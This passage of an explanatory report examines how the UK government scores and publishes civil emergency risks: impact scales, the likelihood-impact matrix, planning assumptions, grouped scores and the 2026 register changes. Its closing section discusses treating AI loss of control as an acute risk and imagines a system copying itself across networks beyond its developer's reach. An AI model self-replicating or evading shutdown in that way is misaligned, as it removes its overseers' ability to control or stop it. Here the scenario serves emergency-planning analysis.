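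The limits for deaths rise fivefold at each step, while those for cost rise tenfold. Eight deaths get the same score as a loss of just under £10 million, and 1,000 deaths the same as a loss of just under £10 billion. If equal scores meant equal harm, a death would be worth about £1.25 million at the bottom of the scale and £10 million near the top. Officials may not intend that exact equivalence, but any method of combining the scores requires weighing lives against money, which is a political judgement as well as a technical one.

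A bigger problem is that the scale for deaths stops too early. On the published scale, a scenario with 1,001 deaths and the 2019 influenza scenario with 820,000 both score 5. If the bands continued to rise fivefold, influenza would score 9. The 2019 edition's estimates of up to 1,500 deaths from poor air quality, 2,000 from a heatwave and 3,000 from severe cold also score 5.

### From 49 scores to one

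The 2019 method divided the seven kinds of harm into more detailed indicators, such as casualties in the UK or disruption to water supplies. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released part of the method paper, which describes a tool that converted owners' answers into a score of 0 to 5 for each indicator. The maximum total was 245, equivalent to 49 indicators each scored at 5. The score sheets for the two disease scenarios show the results.

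| Kind of harm | Influenza pandemic | Emerging infectious disease | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human welfare | 20 | 9 | 45 |
| Behaviour | 9 | 6 | 10 |
| Essential services | 56 | 21 | 125 |
| Security | 19 | 0 | 25 |
| International order | 4 | 0 | 30 |
| Environment | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Economy | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| **Total** | **113** | **40** | **245** |
| **Overall impact score** | **5** | **3** | **5** |

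The public registers say that officials combine the scores into one overall figure, but do not explain how. The two sheets rule out the simplest methods. Influenza had only 46% of the available points and still got the highest overall score, so officials did not convert the total into a proportion of 5. The emerging disease scored 4 for economic cost but 3 overall, so they did not take the highest single score either. For each kind of harm, the sheets recorded the highest score and the breadth of harm, so the rule may have used both. The 2026 guide describes the overall score as "driven by the most severe consequences", which could fit several formulas.

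The weighting matters because essential services accounted for more than half of the 245 points, while the whole economy accounted for five. If the scoring gives much weight to breadth, a risk that slightly disrupts many services could outrank one that does enormous damage to a single thing.

Overall scores can also change a lot when officials learn more. In the 2025 register, failure of water infrastructure had an impact score of 1. In 2026 the Cabinet Office raised it to 5, the maximum, after further analysis found much larger effects on essential services than it had expected. This put the risk in the same cell of the matrix as a pandemic. The reviewers deserve credit for the revision, but it also suggests that some other scores could be badly wrong.

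The 2019 method scored only single events, which left some harm out of the scores. Risk owners listed "linked" risks, which share a cause or cause one another. They also listed "compound" risks, which make each other worse, such as heavy snow during a fuel shortage, but they did not score the combinations. Patrick Vallance complained about this to the Civil Contingencies Secretariat in July 2019.

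The assessment also did not fully cover the harm done by responses to an emergency, such as lockdown. Hallett quoted a government board that warned of this in April 2022. Such measures partly accounted for a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020. Adding that harm would not have changed the influenza scenario's economic score, which was already at the maximum.

### Reading the matrix

Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the quantity instead of adding a fixed amount. A linear chart wide enough to show a 50% risk would squash everything below 1% against the edge. On the likelihood axis, a risk that scores 3 is on average about five times as likely as one that scores 2, but two risks in neighbouring columns could have chances of 4.9% and 5.1%, or of 1.1% and 24%.

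Each score has a confidence rating, which reflects the quality of the evidence, the assumptions in the analysis and outside events that might change the result. The page for each risk has a small matrix, where lines extend from the dot to show the uncertainty. The main matrix has no such lines, so the scores look more certain than they are.

The 2016 assessment plotted a lower and an upper range for each risk, but these were alternative scenarios, one milder and more likely than the reasonable worst case and the other more severe and less likely. They showed how the event itself might vary, whereas today's lines show how far the assessors might be wrong about one scenario, and planners need both kinds of information.

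Rougier argues that asking experts to rate their confidence from 1 to 5 is too ambiguous to be useful, because one expert's 3 may be another's 4. He suggests asking instead for the range in which they are 90% sure their estimate would fall if they repeated the assessment in, say, five years. For the Icelandic eruptions, looking 30 years ahead, his range is 3.8% to 5.0% a year. Over five years that is about 18% to 23%, so the likelihood score would still be 4. Planners can use such a range to judge whether new evidence is likely to move the risk to another column.

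In 2019 officials also divided the matrix into red, amber, yellow and green. Red risks were likely to need their own plans, while generic plans for common consequences would cover risks with limited or moderate impact. For significant but less likely risks, officials had to judge whether a specific or generic plan was better. Emerging infectious disease was amber. A colour code makes readers more likely to dwell on a risk's position, which the 2019 foreword warned against.

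### How much should likelihood count?

The Royal Academy of Engineering told the government in 2021 that "likelihood should not be the main driver for prioritisation", because it is hard to assess with confidence across all risks. The Academy wanted impact and preparedness to drive decisions instead. Hallett agreed that likelihood should have less weight. Oliver Letwin, a former minister responsible for resilience, told the Inquiry that a very unlikely event with a huge impact will still have that impact if it happens. Vallance and Walport also thought focusing on likelihood was a mistake.

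In their *M1 Closing Submissions* (2023), Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice UK and its Northern Ireland counterpart went further, proposing that officials use likelihood only for an initial test of plausibility and then stop ranking risks by it. There is some evidence that likelihood distracted people during the pandemic. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports that Mark Sedwill, a former cabinet secretary, told the Inquiry that the government was slow to act decisively early on because it was too focused on how likely the reasonable worst case was.

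The argument for scoring likelihood is that money is limited. Rougier shows formally that the expected yearly loss from a type of event is roughly the chance of a large one multiplied by the loss it would cause. This approximation holds if smaller events do little damage by comparison and two large ones are very unlikely in the same year. Cyber attacks may not meet the first condition, because many small ones can add up. When both conditions hold, the risks in the top right corner of the matrix have the largest expected losses, so it makes sense to look at them first.

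Ignoring likelihood once a risk has passed a plausibility test would discard a lot of information. The 2016 threshold was a 1 in 20,000 chance over five years. An event that only just met it would rank equally with an event of the same impact that had a 1 in 5 chance, even though the second is 4,000 times as likely and few people would want to spend the same amount on both.

Part of the dispute, though, is about the impact scale. A 5% chance of 820,000 deaths is an expected loss of 41,000 lives, while a 25% chance of 2,000 deaths is an expected loss of 500. Both scenarios score 5 for deaths, so only likelihood separates them, and the one with the far smaller expected loss ranks higher. Extending the scale upwards would deal with this without abandoning likelihood.

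The Academy's point about preparedness is harder to fit on a matrix, because neither axis measures how much harm the next pound spent would prevent. Spending decisions should take this into account, since that pound may prevent more harm if it goes towards an unlikely event with no plan than towards a likely one that the country already handles well.

Covid-19 is weaker evidence against scoring likelihood than the Inquiry's witnesses suggested. Pandemic influenza was already at the top of the government's list. The emerging disease scenario was so small that it scored only 3 for impact, and ranking risks by impact alone would still have put it well below influenza.

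## From the classified scores to planning assumptions and the public register

Hospitals need to know how many beds to prepare, and councils need to know how many people they may have to shelter. A scored list of scenarios doesn't provide these figures, so the Cabinet Office compares the consequences of emergencies, whatever their causes. For each consequence that many risks share, such as casualties or loss of power, officials find the scenario where it is greatest. That scenario is the driver risk, and its figure for that consequence becomes the planning assumption.

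### How one scenario sets the figure

The 2019 edition explained this with a made-up example. A flood causes 1,000 casualties, a terrorist attack 400, an industrial accident 200 and public disorder 50. Planners should therefore prepare for 1,000 casualties, and the flood is the driver risk. A health service that can cope with the flood should also have room for the casualties from any one of the other three.

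In the 2019 planning assumptions, pandemic influenza set the figures for both deaths and casualties. Planners were to prepare for 820,000 excess deaths (deaths above the usual number) and 32.8 million casualties. The Cabinet Office keeps national stockpiles and expert response teams that it could use in many kinds of emergency.

This makes the plan depend almost entirely on one scenario, the driver risk, so any error in that scenario's estimate carries into the plan. In the example, halving the casualties from the flood cuts the planning assumption to 500, while doubling those from the terrorist attack to 800 changes nothing.

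The rule also limits the effect of adding a new scenario. If officials had added a coronavirus pandemic with 400,000 deaths to the 2019 edition, influenza would still have set the planning assumption for deaths at 820,000. The new scenario would have helped only if planners had also looked at the capabilities it required, such as contact tracing, because they could not tell from the largest number how to stop a disease.

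Local Resilience Forums use the planning assumptions to judge whether their own plans are big enough, but they first have to convert the national figures into local ones. For a pandemic, population is a reasonable starting point. The 820,000 deaths were 1.25% of the population that officials assumed, so an area with a million people would plan for about 12,500. The same calculation would be useless for a flood, which could cause all 1,000 casualties in one forum's area and none in the next.

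Each forum therefore produces a community risk register for its own area. According to the Cabinet Office, all of them give high priority to flooding, pandemics, terrorism, severe weather and interruptions to supplies such as water. Other risks vary by area. Lincolnshire plans for North Sea surges, Derbyshire for the safety of its reservoirs and dams, and Cumbria for the loss of satellite navigation.

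### When emergencies coincide

Planning for the largest single figure works if emergencies come one at a time. If the flood and the terrorist attack in the example happened in the same week, there would be 1,400 casualties, 40% more than planners had prepared for. The total could be even higher, because the flood might close roads that ambulances need to reach the victims of the attack.

For short, unrelated emergencies, such a coincidence is very unlikely. If two events each last two weeks and each have a 5% chance of happening in five years, the chance that they overlap is about 1 in 26,000. Few planners would pay for enough capacity to handle both at once. But some emergencies last much longer, and during a two-year pandemic the same two-week event would have about a 2% chance of happening. Many emergencies are also not independent of each other.

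A single storm can flood a town and bring down its power lines. Owners listed such linked and compound risks in 2019 but did not score the combinations, so the lists could not raise a planning assumption. Vallance complained about this six months before Covid-19 reached the UK, and Hallett later found that the assessments had taken too little account of the connections between risks.

A scenario can include some of these knock-on effects. For example, the 2026 entry for a national power outage covers what the Cabinet Office calls a "domino effect" across water, communications and transport, and draws on the voltage surge that cut power across Spain and Portugal in 2025. This approach covers a cascade that starts from one failure, but does not help with an unrelated emergency that begins while the first is still going on.

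The government mainly responds by asking risk owners to look for connections between risks. In *National Security* (2026), a written answer about simultaneous events, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament that policy makers "are encouraged" to identify linked and compound risks at every update, which is weaker than a requirement. The government is also relying on its new digital platform, the Risk and Insight Navigator, which should make connections easier to trace by putting all the assessments in one system.

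After officials identify a connection between two emergencies, they still have to estimate the harm the two would do together. The 87 standalone risks in the 2026 register form 3,741 possible pairs, far too many to score. Officials could start with emergencies that last for months and with pairs that have a common cause. The Cabinet Office does not appear to have published a rule for including combined harm in the planning assumptions.

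Exercises are another way to find out what happens when several things go wrong at once. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee wants the law to require companies and public bodies to run regular stress tests. The Cabinet Office already advises infrastructure operators to consider how their plans would work if, for example, power and water failed at the same time. In 2027 the government will hold its largest home defence exercise in decades to test its readiness for hybrid attacks, which combine methods such as cyber attack and sabotage. An exercise covers only a few combinations of risks but, unlike their individual scores, it can reveal that two plans depend on the same staff or generators.

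### What the public register leaves out

Only government and its local partners see the planning assumptions and the full set of scenarios. The public can read the National Risk Register, which the UK government based directly on the classified assessment for the first time in 2023. Oliver Dowden, then Deputy Prime Minister, wrote in the foreword that the government had left out information only for specific reasons, such as national security or commercial confidentiality.

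Most entries keep the scenario and its scores for likelihood and impact. The Cabinet Office omits some highly sensitive subjects and describes others without scores. The trade magazine Professional Security noted that the 2023 register gave no likelihood or impact for a conventional attack on the UK or its partners, and said this was understandable in an unclassified document.

The government can also group several sensitive risks and publish an average score for them, rather than publishing each one in full or leaving them all out. This grouping is easy to miss on the 2026 matrix, which has 73 reference numbers for 95 risks. Three of the missing 22 are probably the conventional attack scenarios, and most of the others seem to share a position with related risks.

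An average can be badly misleading. If a group contains one risk with an impact score of 1 and another with a 5, the published score is 3, which is wrong for both. Averaging the scores also tends to understate the harm, because each step up the scale multiplies the impact. If the milder event would kill four people and the worse one 2,000, the average is 1,002 deaths. That scores 5 on the published scale, whereas a 3 means between 41 and 200 deaths.

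Averaging likelihood scores has the same effect. If one attack has a 0.1% chance and another a 30% chance, they score 1 and 5, and the group appears as a 3, which means a 1–5% chance. But the chance that at least one happens is just over 30%.

The Record, a cyber security news site, found the problem in the 2023 edition. One scenario was a cyber attack that shut down the whole electricity transmission system, so that everyone without a backup generator lost power at once. That could be catastrophic, but the government had grouped it with all the other cyber attacks, and the group ranked below conventional attacks on infrastructure for impact. For a business that depends on the grid, the written scenario is a better guide than the group's position on the matrix.

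There is good reason to hide some of the detail, because an attacker could use separate scores for each target to see which ones the government considers most exposed. But the House of Lords National Resilience Committee thinks the government is too cautious. It argues that the public does not have a full picture of hostile activity by Russia, China and Iran, and that people would respond to frankness with trust rather than alarm. The government could probably say much more about attacks that are already happening without publishing a score for every target.

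### From the 2025 register to the 2026 register

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) covers 89 risks. The Cabinet Office counts 87 standalone risks and eight "linked scenarios" in the 2026 edition, for a total of 95. These linked scenarios seem to be variants of one risk, such as flooding from the sea, from rivers and from surface water, and not linked risks in the 2019 sense. So 95 is probably the figure to compare with 89. Seven additions and one removal account for the increase of six.

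The accompanying guide describes these seven additions:

- interference in the UK's democratic processes
- a cyber attack on data infrastructure
- a cyber attack on water infrastructure
- national disruption to data infrastructure
- digital resilience failure, meaning a widespread collapse of IT systems
- significant disruption to the criminal justice system
- accidental damage to the national gas transmission network.

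The Cabinet Office also gives a total of seven in its press release, but it includes a cyber attack on police systems, which is not in the guide's list, so the two documents together name eight risks. Perhaps officials counted one of the eight as a revision of an older entry.

The removed risk was disruption to Russian gas supplies, which the Cabinet Office dropped because the UK now relies on them less. The additions don't necessarily mean that the country has become more dangerous. The entry for digital resilience failure, for example, builds on lessons from July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, but the vulnerability existed before the register included it.

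The new cyber entries also show how little readers can learn from a grouped score. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes three different scenarios. In the first, attackers break into data centres where many companies keep their servers, and restoring the lost information could take years. In the second, they destroy the software that a water company uses to run its equipment, and supplies to a large population take several months to recover. In the third, police forces lose access to intelligence and other critical information. All three have the same likelihood of 5–25% and the same moderate impact, with up to 200 deaths. One would expect this if the government had averaged them as a group.

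Digital resilience failure has its own position on the matrix, apparently with a score of 4 on both axes. Infosecurity Magazine gives its likelihood as 1% to more than 25% and its impact as moderate to catastrophic. Those ranges probably show the uncertainty around the two scores, and each covers three of the five bands on its axis.

The water risks illustrate the effect of grouping. Water infrastructure failure now has an impact score of 5, up from 1 in 2025. Schools, hospitals and care homes would struggle without water, and an outage that affected hundreds of thousands of customers or lasted for weeks could overwhelm the usual response. The Cabinet Office says the authorities might then consider evacuating people to areas that still had water. Yet a cyber attack that cuts off water to a large population scores only 3. Losing water does the same harm whether or not a hacker caused it, so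 the gap between the scores probably owes more to averaging, or to a smaller assumed outage, than to the cause.

For readers outside government, the change was abrupt. In August 2026 the Business Continuity Institute, a professional body for people who plan how organisations keep working in a crisis, listed water failure and a pandemic as the most severe risks in the new register (*Why Horizon Scanning Matters*, 2026). For the previous 18 months, the published impact score had placed water failure at the bottom. The classified assessment may have changed sooner, because risk owners now update it continuously, while the Cabinet Office refreshes the register only "at appropriate intervals".

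The planning assumption for loss of water may also have risen, if water infrastructure failure is its driver risk, but that figure is not public.

### Chronic risks and artificial intelligence

Climate change and antimicrobial resistance, the growing ability of microbes to survive medicines, could do more harm than most of the risks on the matrix. The matrix omits them because the method has no good way to score them. A likelihood score needs an event that may or may not happen in the assessment period, and antimicrobial resistance is already happening. A planning assumption needs a peak, but the harm from a chronic risk can build up for decades. In 2019, risk owners described a surge in organised crime so that there was an event to score, but this scenario left out the harm that organised crime routinely does.

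Chronic risks were removed in 2022, but a separate assessment of them, the Cabinet Office and Government Office for Science's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, did not come out until July 2025. Professional Security thought it "a shame" that the 2023 register named several chronic risks, including artificial intelligence (AI), without updating the assessment of them. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers 26 risks, among them AI, organised crime and reliance on global supply chains, and runs in parallel with the register. It has its own method, so a reader cannot compare AI and a flood on the same matrix.

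Some risks don't fit clearly in either document. A member of Parliament asked how the government had considered climate tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes in ways that are hard to reverse. Jarvis (2025), in *Climate Change*, replied that the register focuses on acute risks likely to occur over the next two to five years. A tipping point could cause sudden damage but still fall outside that period.

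The government has tried to connect the two documents through the risk owners. The Cabinet Office says that at every update owners must now provide evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, show up in acute risks and make them worse. This rule is firmer than the one on linked and compound risks, which owners are only encouraged to look for. The owner of a cyber attack scenario, for example, has to consider that AI can automate attacks, speed them up and let less skilled people carry them out. If the rule works, the scores for cyber attacks and other acute risks should reflect some of the danger from AI, but the published scores do not show how much of any change is due to AI.

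In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered that the 2025 register refers to AI as a chronic risk and that the Chronic Risks Analysis also covers it. The 2026 register kept that classification. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has its own AI risk register, which does include loss-of-control scenarios.

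There is a reasonable case for the government's approach, because AI affects many risks at once and a single AI entry would capture little of that. The director of MI5, quoted by the House of Lords National Resilience Committee, has said that AI is "supercharging" threats ranging from cyber attacks to biological weapons. A loss-of-control scenario might also duplicate existing scenarios, since its most obvious consequences, such as failed networks and interrupted services, already appear under cyber attack and digital resilience failure.

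A specific AI emergency, however, is different from the growing influence of AI. If a system began copying itself across computer networks and its developer could not stop it, the government would face a discrete event that needed an emergency response, which is how the government defines an acute risk. Plans for an IT outage would help keep hospitals running, but they would not settle who could order a data centre to shut down, how officials would find copies running abroad, or which department was in charge. The influenza plans had a similar gap, because they did little to prepare the country to stop a virus from spreading.

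Scoring such a scenario would be difficult. There is no long record of similar events, as there is for volcanic eruptions, and the usual test for an attack assumes a human attacker with intent. Officials would also have to choose between the two-year period for malicious risks and the five-year period for accidents. The shorter period seems more suitable for a technology that changes this quickly. These problems would justify a low confidence rating, but they are a poor reason for leaving the scenario out.

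The government assesses long-term climate change as a chronic risk but still includes heatwaves and floods in the acute register. It could do the same with AI, starting with the science department's scenarios. While those scenarios remain only in that department's register, they do not feed into the planning assumptions that other departments and Local Resilience Forums use.
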